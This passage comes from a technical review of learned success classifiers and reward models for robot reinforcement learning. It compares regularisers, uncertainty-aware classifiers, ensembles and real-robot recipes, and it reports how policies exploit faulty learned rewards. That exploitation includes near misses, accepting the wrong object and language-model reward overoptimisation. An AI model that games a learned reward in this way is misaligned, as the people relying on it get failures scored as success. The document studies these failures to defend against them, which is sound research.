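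It is unclear how far these findings apply to a classifier trained on goal images. The states in Blondé and colleagues' study had at most 376 numbers (for the humanoid), far fewer than even a small camera image. Their positive examples came from whole demonstrations, whereas goal images show only the end of a task. The results support regularising an adversarial classifier, but are weak evidence about which regulariser is best for images. As with the mixup results, the scores measure policy performance, so they don't show whether any regulariser reduces false positives.

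Later work has not settled the question. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation appeared to make training more stable, and that a penalty on large weights appeared to help in a real-world experiment, but it did not test either effect rigorously. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues used a gradient penalty by default and searched for a better formula to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. The formula they found outperformed the standard ones on unseen simulated tasks, so the choice of formula still matters even with a smoother discriminator.

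### A smooth classifier can use the wrong feature

A classifier with a limited slope can still respond to the wrong part of the image. In the earlier example, where the classifier sorts the mug photographs by the arm's position, the logit could rise gradually as the arm moves left. This smooth reward would guide the policy towards the wrong behaviour. An information bottleneck doesn't rule this out either, since the arm's position may be enough to separate the training images within the information budget.

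Żołna and colleagues showed that camera-based discriminators rely on irrelevant features. They trained simulated arms to lift, stack and insert objects, using 100 human demonstrations per task and images of 64 by 64 pixels. A standard discriminator, trained with augmented images, worked for lifting a red block, but training failed when they added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration from the layout alone.

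To check this explanation, the researchers started the robot's attempts from the same layouts as the demonstrations, so the classifier could not use the positions of the extra blocks to tell attempts from demonstrations. The policy then performed much better.

As Xu and Denil also argued, the problem gets worse as the policy improves, because fewer relevant differences remain between its attempts and the demonstrations.

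Żołna and colleagues argue that general regularisation cannot solve this problem. The discriminator has to respond to the red block's position, and a general limit does not distinguish that block from the others. Strong regularisation could make the problem worse if the irrelevant feature is easier to learn. They tried spectral normalisation, which performed slightly better than the standard discriminator but still failed with the extra blocks.

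Their solution is to show the discriminator images that contain only irrelevant differences. They use the first ten frames of each demonstration and each attempt, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator can tell these early frames apart, it must be using something other than task progress, such as the layout or the lighting. The discriminator therefore maximises

G(demonstrations, attempts) − c × G(early demonstration frames, early attempt frames)

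G is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss, so a higher value means better classification. The switch c is 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and training then pushes it to misclassify them. Otherwise, c is 0 and the extra term disappears.

The team also ended an attempt early if the discriminator's score stayed above the attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps most successes out of the negatives, which reduces the mislabelling that also affects VICE. The table shows the best reward, out of a maximum of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. All four versions used early stopping.

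| Task | Constraint on early frames | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | No | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | Yes | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | No | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | Yes | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, the policy needed both the constraint and augmentation. With the constraint, the discriminator's scores for 25 held-out demonstrations matched its scores for the training demonstrations. Without it, scores for the training demonstrations approached 1 while those for the held-out demonstrations fell below 0.5, so the discriminator was classifying expert behaviour as the robot's.

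The constraint works only on irrelevant features that are visible in the early frames. It could correct for a different gripper colour, which Żołna and colleagues also tested successfully, but not for an arm pose that appears only at the end of a demonstration. A set of goal photographs has no early frames, so applying the same idea there would require a person to photograph unfinished scenes under the same conditions as the goal images, including the same arm pose. The constraint also does not help with a near miss such as the clip with one prong in place, where the classifier responds to the right object but scores it wrongly.

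More recent papers also treat irrelevant features as a separate problem. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that they can lead a policy to states with no meaningful behaviour, and proposes a penalty that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across subsets of the data. In the traffic simulations of *DecompGAIL*, gradient penalties modestly improved a standard discriminator, but interactions between other road users that were irrelevant to the car being judged still misled it. The paper's own method, which separates relevant interactions from irrelevant ones, performed much better.

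## Classifiers that report their uncertainty, 2021 to 2024

An ordinary classifier may score an unfamiliar image at 0.99 or 0.01 with no sign that the score is a guess. The regularisers in the previous sections make extreme scores less likely but do not measure how much training data supports a score. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built a success classifier whose score moves towards 0.5 where data are scarce. An unfamiliar state therefore earns some reward, which encourages the robot to explore it. Other researchers instead lower the reward wherever a model is unsure.

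### Fitting the classifier once for each label

MURAL uses conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), an older method from information theory. To score a state, the program adds it to the training set as a success, trains the classifier until the loss stops falling, and records the probability of success, a, that the classifier now gives this state. It then changes the label to failure, trains again and records the probability of failure, b. The score is

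a / (a + b)

The division is needed because a and b come from different fits and rarely add up to 1.

Suppose the arm has left the mug at the far edge of the table hundreds of times, and the training set lists all of those states as failures. Adding one more with a success label barely changes the fit, so a might be 0.2 and b 0.98, for a score of 0.17. If the mug then falls on its side for the first time, no training example contradicts either label, so both fits succeed, with a and b at perhaps 0.95 each, and the score is 0.5. A mug on the coaster, close to the goal examples, might have a = 0.99 and b = 0.3, for a score of 0.77.

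The formula is also justified in theory because it minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with a learner who knows the true label in advance. That learner would give the true label a probability of a or b, depending on the label, so the regret under CNML is log(a + b) whichever label is true. Any other score would raise the regret for one of the labels.

### How the score falls with repeated visits

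Li and colleagues work out the exact score when states are discrete and the classifier learns a separate probability for each. Suppose that a state appears g times among the goal examples and n times among the robot's attempts. With one more success added, the best-fitting probability of success is (g + 1)/(n + g + 1). With one more failure added, the probability of failure is (n + 1)/(n + g + 1). Normalising these gives

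(g + 1) / (n + g + 2)

For a state that never appears among the goal examples, g is 0 and the score is 1/(n + 2).

| Visits to a non-goal state | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undetermined | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.01 |

The score from an ordinary classifier of this kind drops to zero after a single visit to a state, so the robot gets no reward for returning to a state that might lead somewhere useful. The CNML score falls gradually, like the bonuses for rarely visited states that other exploration methods add to the reward.

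The gradual fall also limits how much reward a robot can collect by mistake. If the program updates the classifier after every visit, the first 100 visits to a non-goal state give a total reward of about 4.2. A frozen classifier that wrongly scores the state at 0.99 would give 99 over the same visits.

CNML, like VICE, can't distinguish a failure from a success that looks identical. If 100 goal examples and 100 visits share that appearance, CNML gives the failure and the success the same score, 101/202, or 0.5. MURAL also labels real successes as negatives, like VICE.

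Training a neural network on one state also affects the scores of similar states. This can make exploration more purposeful, because an unfamiliar state near the goal examples scores higher than an equally unfamiliar one near known failures. But CNML also requires a network that cannot fit arbitrary labels. Camera noise makes almost every image new, and a large network trained to convergence could probably fit either label to each one. Both a and b would then be close to 1, and the score would be about 0.5 nearly everywhere. Li and colleagues did not face this problem because their classifiers received measurements such as object positions instead of images.

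### Replacing full training with one step

Exact CNML requires two complete training runs for every state the program scores. On the graphics processor that Li and colleagues used, this took 15 to 21 seconds per state, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for an ordinary classifier. Their robots collected 1,000 states in each round of learning, so scoring one round's states would have taken hours.

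| Task | Ordinary classifier | MURAL | Exact CNML (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 24 s | 39 s | 4 h 14 min |
| Pushing a puck | 25 s | 44 s | 5 h 44 min |
| Opening a door | 20 s | 39 s | 5 h 45 min |
| Lifting a ball | 20 s | 41 s | 5 h 45 min |
| Ant in a maze | 37 s | 74 s | 4 h 48 min |
| Repositioning an object by hand | 48 s | 70 s | 4 h 53 min |

MURAL speeds up the calculation with meta-learning, which Xie and colleagues had used to adapt a classifier to a new task from five images. The many training runs that CNML needs are nearly identical, since each uses the same data plus one extra point. MURAL therefore learns starting weights θ from which a single step of gradient descent comes close to the result of a full run:

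θ′ = θ − α∇L(data plus the extra point, θ)

Here L is the classification loss and α is the step size. To learn θ, the program takes stored states, adds each to the data once as a success and once as a failure, and adjusts θ so that the loss is low after the step. To score a new state, it takes one step from θ for each label and normalises the two results. Scoring a state takes about 0.009 seconds, roughly 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than exact CNML. More steps bring the scores closer to the exact ones, but Li and colleagues found that one was enough for good performance.

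A single added point can have little effect on training when the dataset is large. If training cycles through 2,048 points in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 contains the added point. The team therefore includes it in every batch at a reduced weight, which leaves the overall loss unchanged. They also give more weight to nearby training points, so that distant ones interfere less with the score.

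For each update, the program samples 2,048 states, half of them goal examples and half the robot's own states. If the replay buffer holds 100,000 states, one that the robot has visited eight times has about an 8% chance of appearing in the sample. The sequence of scores 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 is therefore an idealisation. In practice, the score of a false positive falls mostly because the robot keeps visiting similar states.

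### MURAL's results

Li and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. Two were mazes for a moving point, and one was a maze for a four-legged ant. In three others, a robot arm pushed a puck, opened a door or lifted a ball to a point above the table. In the last, a robotic hand repositioned an object. Each task came with 150 goal examples, and each method had five runs.

The main baseline was VICE, which the team tuned with and without mixup and weight decay. The other baselines were VICE with bonuses for unfamiliar states, exploration methods that don't use the goal examples, a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal, a reward given only on success, and a reward based on straight-line distance. According to the paper, MURAL outperformed the earlier goal-reaching and exploration methods on every task, and did at least about as well as the distance reward. The success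 rates appear in the paper as learning curves, without a table of final values.

The researchers also plotted the rewards of the different classifiers in a zigzag maze. An ordinary classifier trained to convergence gave hardly any reward at positions away from the goal. Weight decay and early stopping made the reward rise more smoothly, but it didn't identify the goal accurately and could lead the policy into a dead end.

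Several further tests help to explain MURAL's advantage:

- Taking one gradient step without first learning the starting weights worked much worse.
- When the team removed the goal examples from the CNML classifier and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward, performance was poor. A bonus for unfamiliar states was therefore not enough.
- When they scrambled the maze's coordinates, so that neighbouring states no longer looked similar, MURAL still solved the task in most runs and VICE did not. MURAL did better with the original coordinates.

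In one comparison, MURAL covered only about 70% of the state space by the end of training and left regions leading away from the goal largely unexplored.

These results concern a classifier that gives too little guidance. Li and colleagues did not measure how often their classifier accepted failures, and they name real-world problems as future work. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) also uses a meta-learned CNML classifier, but to choose practice goals.

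### Whether to reward an unfamiliar state

A more common way to estimate uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on states like their training data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose three classifiers score an unfamiliar state at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and all three score a familiar state at 0.5. The robot would prefer the unfamiliar state if the reward were the average score, but the familiar state if the reward were the lowest score.

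| Reward | Unfamiliar state | Familiar state |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus 3 × variance | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Adding the standard deviation is an optimistic design that sends the robot towards unfamiliar states. Using the lowest score or penalising variance is pessimistic and keeps the robot in states where the classifiers agree.

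Optimism makes sense when the classifier continues to learn. If the unfamiliar state is a failure, the robot visits it, the program adds it to the negatives, and the scores fall, so the mistake wastes only a few attempts. The active queries of Singh and colleagues can similarly correct a high score by having a person label the image. If the classifier is frozen, however, the three scores never change. The robot receives a reward of 0.84 for every step it spends in the unfamiliar state, so training encourages the policy to stay there.

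Pessimism is the safer choice for a frozen classifier. It can keep an adaptive classifier from improving, because a robot that avoids an unfamiliar success never collects the data that would raise that success's score. For example, if the goal images show books only in the left half of the shelf, the robot may never learn that the right half is also acceptable.

An optimistic reward attracts the robot to unfamiliar states, which can include spills and collisions. A simulator can restore a broken mug, but a real one stays broken even after the classifier is updated. Where mistakes could cause serious damage, a pessimistic reward is the better choice even if the classifier keeps learning, unless something else restricts where the robot explores.

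Optimism also assumes that visiting a state reduces the uncertainty about it. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) trains an ensemble to predict what happens next, and the models' predictions converge once data from the visited states are added to the training set. But if the gripper hides the mug from the camera, more images from the same angle won't show whether the mug is on the coaster. *UBP2* (2026) therefore uses a measure for its reward model that separates uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty that more data cannot remove. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from images, estimates its confidence, partly because an object may be hidden from view.

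### Evidence on optimistic ensembles

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an optimistic reward on simulated robot arms. Their reward models learned from a scripted teacher that repeatedly compared two clips of behaviour and chose the better one. The total reward was

mean of three reward models + β × their standard deviation

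with β shrinking during training, so that the robot explored early and relied on the mean later.

With the smaller of two teaching budgets, the bonus raised the final success rate from 0.94 to 0.99 for opening a drawer, from 0.80 to 0.90 for sweeping an object into place, and from 0.90 to 1.00 for opening a door. It also raised the rate from 0.64 to 0.80 for unlocking a door, but the standard deviation across those five runs was at least 0.40, so that difference could be due to chance. Optimism should work in this setting because the teacher's comparisons continued to correct the reward models as the robot explored. *UBP2* also explores optimistically while collecting comparisons, then switches to a learned policy when the comparison budget runs out.

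### Averaging and pessimism for frozen rewards

A learned reward that works while it is still being updated can fail to train a new policy once it is frozen. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned from comparisons and used them to train new policies from scratch. In one experiment, they trained a simulated running figure together with its reward model for between 1 million and 8 million steps, using the same number of comparisons each time. Longer training improved this original policy but made the new ones worse. They suspect that the better policy supplied mostly clips of good behaviour, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

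They also tested an ensemble in a small simulated world with two rooms. The true reward was for staying in the inner room, and the original policy mostly did so, which left little data about the outer room. Some single reward models gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any state in the inner room. New policies trained on a single model often did much worse than the original, and some earned almost nothing. When the reward was the mean of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

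Averaging works here because random errors partly cancel. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Among 100 unfamiliar states with independent errors, the largest overestimate then averages about 1.1, instead of 2.5 for a single model. The policy still finds the largest error, but that error is less likely to exceed the reward for the real task. McKinney and colleagues used a very simple environment and caution that the benefit may not carry over to larger ones. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) also averages an ensemble, whose members are classifiers that label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

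One model's large error can still make an ensemble's mean score too high, which is the reason for taking the lowest score instead. Searches found no controlled robot experiment with a lowest-score ensemble. The closest case is the insertion system of Vecerik and colleagues, where a double check stopped exploitation. It required two classifiers' scores to pass a threshold, which is the same as applying the threshold to the lower score. But the policy also had no access to the second classifier's internal values, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using the lower score.

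The systematic evidence comes from language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models to predict which of two answers is better. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. It supplied the training labels, a quarter of which the researchers reversed in some experiments to imitate human disagreement, and it also judged the final answers. The team compared the mean with two pessimistic rewards:

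lowest score = min(R₁, …, R₅)

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

In the simplest test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the program chose the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the larger model's rating of the chosen answer eventually fell with the mean reward and noisy labels, but it did not fall with either pessimistic reward.

The pessimistic rewards were less effective on their own when reinforcement learning changed the language model, reducing exploitation but not eliminating it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model prevented exploitation without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a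 theoretical method that also uses the worst case over an ensemble.

These settings do not transfer directly to a success classifier. In the simplest test, Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5, but their rewards were not probabilities. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the same λ would lower a classifier's mean score by at most 0.125. A robot that starts with a random policy also has no competent original model to stay close to.

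Another limit is that taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model gets the state right. Coste and colleagues trained their five models on identical data, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples, so the models may well share mistakes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that even two robot reward models from different projects both gave high scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer. In such a case the lower score is still high, and the models' agreement would wrongly suggest that they were certain.

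### Limiting the predicted return

A policy can also learn behaviour that fails, even when its reward is correct, if the critic overestimates the return from an unfamiliar state. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, add a penalty for such overestimates to the critic's training loss.

Their method, VPACE, learns from goal examples, but its main version has no success classifier. It gives a fixed reward of 1 to the goal examples and −1 to every state the robot records. It also assumes that a completed task stays completed, so no state should be worth more than one in which the task is already done. The upper limit, Q_max, is the critic's average prediction for the goal examples. The lower limit, Q_min, is the return from receiving the lowest reward forever. For a predicted return Q, the penalty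 is

λ × [max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)²]

averaged over the robot's stored steps. If Q_max is 8 and λ is 10, a prediction of 11 adds 10 × 3² = 90 to the loss, while a prediction of 6 adds nothing.

VPACE also trains separate policies for simple skills such as reaching, grasping and lifting, each with its own examples. During training, the program switches between these policies and the main one, which gives the robot more varied experience. This variety made the overestimation worse. Without the penalty, performance on a simulated arm's harder tasks declined during training. The critic predicted higher returns than those of the goal examples when the gripper held both blocks at once or had almost inserted the wrong block, so the policies went to those states instead of the goal. The rewards for these states were correctly negative, although the behaviour would look from the outside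 like exploitation of a faulty classifier.

Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks, with five runs of each method, and on two tasks with a physical robot. It consistently solved all the simulated arm's tasks, including stacking blocks and inserting one into a slot with less than 1 mm of clearance. The real arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200 minutes, using 50 examples for each task and skill. A method with the same fixed rewards but without the extra skills and penalty solved neither real task. The robot located the drawer and the door with a printed marker, so the experiment did not test learning from raw images.

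On the other two groups of simulated tasks, the penalty generally made no difference, possibly because those tasks were simpler. Some policies for a robotic hand performed reasonably well even though the critic's predictions far exceeded the limit. Without the extra skills, the penalty either improved performance or had no effect. Changing λ from 10 to 1 or 100 made no difference. Two existing methods of restraining a critic, one penalising large predictions and the other penalising the predicted returns of unfamiliar actions, achieved no successes in the same comparison.

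Ablett and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for unfamiliar states to the fixed rewards, but it did not help. They suggest that the bonus drew the policy away from the task. Li and colleagues similarly found that exploration worked better when the goal examples guided it.

VPACE can use a learned classifier in place of the fixed rewards. This version reached similar performance but usually took longer. With an unbounded reward such as the logit, a classifier can score a failure higher than any real success. VPACE's penalty would probably reduce the effect of this error, because the critic could then value the failure only about as highly as the goal examples. The penalty has no effect if the classifier scores a near miss exactly like a success, because the predicted return stays within the limit.

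## Classifier recipes on real robots, 2022 to 2026

Researchers training physical robots usually combine several of these remedies, and two recipes recur between 2022 and 2026. In the first, the classifier keeps learning from the robot's own attempts, as in VICE, and the designers add several regularisers at once. In the second, an operator collects failures that look like successes, trains the classifier on them once, then freezes it.

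### REBOOT: four regularisers on one classifier

Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023), in *REBOOT*, taught a four-fingered robot hand to turn a held object to a chosen direction. The objects were a three-pronged piece, a T-shaped pipe and a toy football, and an attempt succeeded if the object ended up within 5 degrees of the target. The policy received the finger positions, plus images from one camera overhead and one in the palm. A separate policy, trained on human demonstrations, picked up dropped objects so the hand could practise without a person present.

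The classifier learned from 400 goal images per task, collected over 16 placements of the object. For each placement, a person put the object in the palm in the correct pose, and the fingers closed for one second and then moved at random for another 1.5 seconds. This gave 25 images. The random movements probably made the classifier less likely to rely on one arrangement of the fingers.

Hu and colleagues used VICE because they expected a policy to find ways of fooling a simpler classifier. Each training batch contained 256 goal images and 256 images from the replay buffer. With the mixup terms written out, the loss is

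λ L(D(x̃), yᵢ) + (1 − λ) L(D(x̃), yⱼ) + 10(‖∇D‖ − 1)²

Here x̃ is a blend of two images with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, L is the cross-entropy and D is the classifier. The first two terms are ordinary mixup. They blend the losses for the two labels instead of blending the labels, which gives the same result because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The last term is the gradient penalty.

| Part of the recipe | Setting |
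|---|---|
| Mixup | α = 1, so every blending weight is equally likely |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 |
| Gradient penalty | weight 10, target slope 1 |
| Dropout | 0.5 on the image features, 0.1 before the output layer |
| Image network | MobileNetV3-Small, with weights already trained on ImageNet photographs |
| Classifier updates | after each episode |

Under the usual convention, label smoothing of 0.2 changes the labels 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1. The scores that minimise the loss on the training images then lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Since the reward is log p, it lies between about −2.3 and −0.1 at those scores. Without smoothing, the reward for a clearly recognised failure could fall without limit.

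The gradient penalty is strong at this weight. A slope of 1.2 adds 0.4 to the loss and a slope of 2 adds 10, whereas a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image has a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Training therefore has to keep the slope close to 1, even if this makes the classification worse.

Some of these regularisers have similar effects. Mixup and label smoothing both discourage extreme logits, while mixup and the gradient penalty both discourage sudden jumps in the classifier's output between a failure and a success. If the designers removed one, the others might partly make up for it.

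REBOOT also reuses recordings from earlier tasks, which make up half of each batch that trains the policy. A classifier for the new task would give these recordings hardly any reward, since they don't show the new goal. Hu and colleagues therefore used the original task's classifier to compute rewards for recordings of other objects, and kept those rewards fixed. They used the new classifier for earlier recordings of the same object, so those rewards changed as the classifier was trained.

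With this reused data, the hand reached an 80% success rate on the three-pronged object after about 6 hours, 60% on the pipe after 6 hours and 30% on the football after 5 hours. Without it, similar results took more than 10 hours on the three-pronged object and 13 hours on the pipe, and the football policy reached only 20% after at least 16 hours. Hu and colleagues attribute the low football result partly to the pickup policy, which picked up the football in only 37% of attempts, compared with 61% and 67% for the other objects. The final success rates are therefore a poor measure of the classifier's quality.

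### MEDAL++: slow updates and a restricted view

MEDAL++, a system by Sharma and colleagues, alternates between a policy that does the task and one that undoes it, running each for 200 steps, so the robot can practise with few human resets. Each policy has its own adversarial classifier.

A person first recorded 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. The last 20 frames of each demonstration of the task became goal examples, which gave 1,000 images per task without anyone having to collect them separately. The positive examples for the undoing policy were all the earlier frames, because that policy is meant to return the scene to states from which an expert would continue.

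Besides using the spectral normalisation, mixup and random crops described earlier, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier more slowly than the policy because classification is the easier task. On the real robot, they updated the critic networks at every step but the classifiers only every 1,000 steps. A typical run of 300,000 steps therefore had about 300 rounds of classifier updates.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the classifiers less information than the policy. The policy used a wrist camera and a fixed camera beside the robot, but the classifiers received only the wrist view, which the team found regularised them further. The classifier for the task itself also received no measurement of the gripper's position. The wrist view probably helps partly because the camera moves with the arm, so the image does not directly show where the arm is over the table. This makes it harder for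 the classifier to use the arm's position as a shortcut, as it could in the example with the mug photographs.

The undoing classifier did receive the position measurements, because its policy had to bring the arm back to many different starting positions.

The table compares the trained policies with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the demonstrated actions. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

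| Task | Behaviour cloning | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Training took between 10 and 30 hours per task, and a person reset the scene about once an hour. The figures are for the best of several saved versions of each policy, so both columns are probably somewhat too optimistic. They show that practice with a learned reward improved on copying, even for soft objects that are hard to simulate, but they do not measure how much the regularisers contributed.

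### What the ablations tested

Hu and colleagues write that strong regularisation with mixup and a gradient penalty was essential to keep VICE stable on images, and that it also gave the policy a smoother reward. Their ablations, however, varied the reused data. They compared old recordings from different objects, changed the number of stored steps from 30,000 to 60,000, and tried starting from an already trained policy instead of old recordings. No run left out mixup, the gradient penalty, dropout or label smoothing.

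Sharma and colleagues ran their ablations on two simulated tasks. They replaced the learned reward with the true one, removed the ensemble of critics, or stopped using the demonstrations to guide the policy. They did not test the classifier without its regularisers.

The developers' use of "essential" therefore reflects their experience, and they may well be right. Their view agrees with the simulated results of Blondé and colleagues, whose policies collected hardly any reward without a gradient penalty. But Orsini and colleagues found that slow discriminator updates could make explicit regularisers unnecessary on easy tasks, and MEDAL++ also updates its classifiers slowly. The results on real robots show that each combination worked well enough for its tasks, but not which parts were necessary.

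The robot time required helps to explain the gap. Testing REBOOT's full recipe and four versions that each omit one regulariser, with three six-hour runs per version, would take 90 hours for a single object. Both groups also had simulators, where such a comparison would have needed no robot time, although simulated camera images may lack the lighting changes and noise that make overfitting likely on a real robot.

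In a simulated ablation, MEDAL++ learned almost as well from its classifier as from the true reward, so any false positives did not seriously harm the policy. However, the demonstrations mattered more when the reward was learned. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward is noisier.

The demonstrations may also keep the policy from exploiting the classifier. A quarter of each training batch came from them, and an extra loss term trained the policy to copy the expert's actions. The weight of this term fell to a tenth of its initial value over the first 50,000 steps. A policy that stays close to expert behaviour rarely reaches the strange states in which a classifier is most likely to be overconfident. The good result may be due as much to the demonstrations as to the regularised classifier.

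### Freezing the classifier after a few minutes of data

The SERL software supports both recipes. Luo and colleagues present VICE as the remedy for exploitation, but they used an ordinary binary classifier in their experiments with learned rewards. In one task, the arm pressed a flexible cable into a tight clip. In the other, it moved an object back and forth between two bins, with a separate policy for each direction.

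Training started from 20 demonstrations per task and took 31 minutes for cable routing and 105 minutes for the two relocation policies together. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each task. The paper gives neither the number of classifier images nor the reward threshold for these tasks.

For the successor system, HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues train a separate classifier for each task on the roughly 1,200 images described earlier, and add more images where they notice errors. The classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate. With human corrections during training, the system reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of its tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours. According to the HIL-SERL project page, the operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

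A classifier with an accuracy above 95% can still accept near misses. If 50 of the 1,200 images showed a part that was almost inserted, a classifier could accept all 50, get every other image right and still have an accuracy of 95.8%. A designer has to test near misses separately to detect this problem.

Such a test also needs many examples. If a classifier rejects all of 60 independent near misses, its true false-positive rate for such images could still be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 independent near misses without an error. Neighbouring frames in a recording are almost identical, so 300 frames of a single failed insertion would give much weaker evidence.

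### PAKT: near misses as training data

Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately collect near misses. Their system, PAKT, learns precise assembly with HIL-SERL's learning method, but the operator can guide the arm by hand instead of using a 3D mouse. They tested it on four tasks: inserting a peg, seating a computer memory module, and fitting two parts from an electronics production process.

For each task, the negatives included incomplete insertions, unevenly seated parts, other small misalignments and, for the memory module, contact with the wrong slot. Contact with the wrong slot is a wrong-object failure, because the robot performs the right action in the wrong place. A classifier trained only on examples of the arm approaching and the module fully inserted could accept all of these states. Training it on labelled examples of them forces it to use the small differences between complete and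 incomplete insertions.

False positives of this kind are especially harmful in insertion tasks because the robot passes through the wrongly accepted states on its way to success. PAKT's policies took an average of 4.0 seconds to seat the memory module, or 40 steps at ten steps per second. With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, a reward of 1 after 40 steps is worth 0.30 at the start of the attempt. If the classifier accepts a half-seated module five steps earlier, and the episode ends with the first reward, that reward is worth 0.34, so the policy gets a higher return by not finishing the insertion.

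Johannsmeier and Narang state that the hard negatives, which are images of near misses, reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. These images address a clear weakness, but the paper does not show how well they correct it, because it reports neither a false-positive rate nor a comparison with a classifier trained without them.

PAKT's classifier settings include no mixup, gradient penalty or label smoothing, though other choices have a regularising effect. The image network is pretrained on ImageNet and frozen, so most of the classifier cannot adapt to the new images. Training stops after 100 optimisation steps, which leaves little time for the logits to grow. The reward is binary with a confidence threshold of 0.85, so extra confidence above that threshold does not change it.

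The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of 100 trials per task, compared with 85% to 100% for the HIL-SERL baseline. The comparison changed only the controller and the way the operator guided the arm, so the difference does not reflect better classifiers. The success rates on three of the tasks come from a single training run each, and only the memory task had five runs.

### When the scene changes

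A frozen classifier also becomes less reliable when the scene no longer looks like its training images. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied changes in lighting on six tasks with two kinds of robot arm, including inserting a USB plug, wiping a table and operating a circuit breaker. After the lighting changed, the frozen classifier agreed poorly with the operator's judgements of success. A classifier that kept learning from those judgements recovered after each change.

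In EvoHIL, the operator confirms successes while the robot trains. Each confirmed image becomes a positive, and all others become provisional negatives, even those the classifier scored as successes. The classifier therefore cannot create its own positive labels. If it could, an image of the mug on the rim that the classifier scored 0.95 might enter the training set as a success, and the next update would raise the score further.

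This rule can also label real successes as failures, as VICE does. If the classifier recognises a success before the operator confirms it, the reward ends the episode and the image becomes a negative. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias with a formula related to positive-unlabelled learning:

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image)

Here q is the probability that the operator confirms a real success that looks like this image. If q is the same for every image, the classifier's scores are too low but still rank the images correctly. If q varies between images, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose image A shows a success with probability 0.9, but the gripper hides part of the scene and the operator confirms only 40% of such successes. Image B shows a success with probability 0.5, and the operator confirms 80% of those. The probability of a positive training label is then 0.36 for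 A and 0.40 for B, so B ranks higher.

To suppress isolated false positives, EvoHIL gives a reward only if the classifier's score stays above a threshold for several consecutive frames, or if the operator confirms the success. If each frame of a failure had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 three-frame sequences. The check helps with flicker and brief reflections, but not with a stable near miss, such as a mug resting on the rim. The mug looks the same in every frame, so a classifier that accepts the first frame will probably accept the next two as well.

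The training loss also penalises the squared difference between the new logits and those of the original classifier. This discourages abrupt changes to the classifier, although it could preserve some of the original's errors.

The system accepts a new version of the classifier only if its balanced accuracy on held-out images, the average of its accuracies on positives and on negatives, exceeds a threshold. A classifier that labels everything a failure therefore scores only 50%, however many failures the test set contains. When a new version passes, the deployed classifier moves only part of the way towards it.

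Zhang and colleagues evaluate the classifier by its agreement with the operator's confirmations, because they have no independent record of which attempts succeeded. This measure shows whether the classifier keeps up with a change in lighting, but not how often the policy earned a reward for a failure. EvoHIL does not recompute stored rewards, so a false reward from before an update stays in the replay buffer.

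### How the two recipes compare

| System | Positive examples per task | Negative examples per task | Person's role while the robot trains | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBOOT | 400 goal images | The robot's own recordings | None during normal practice | 30% to 80% |
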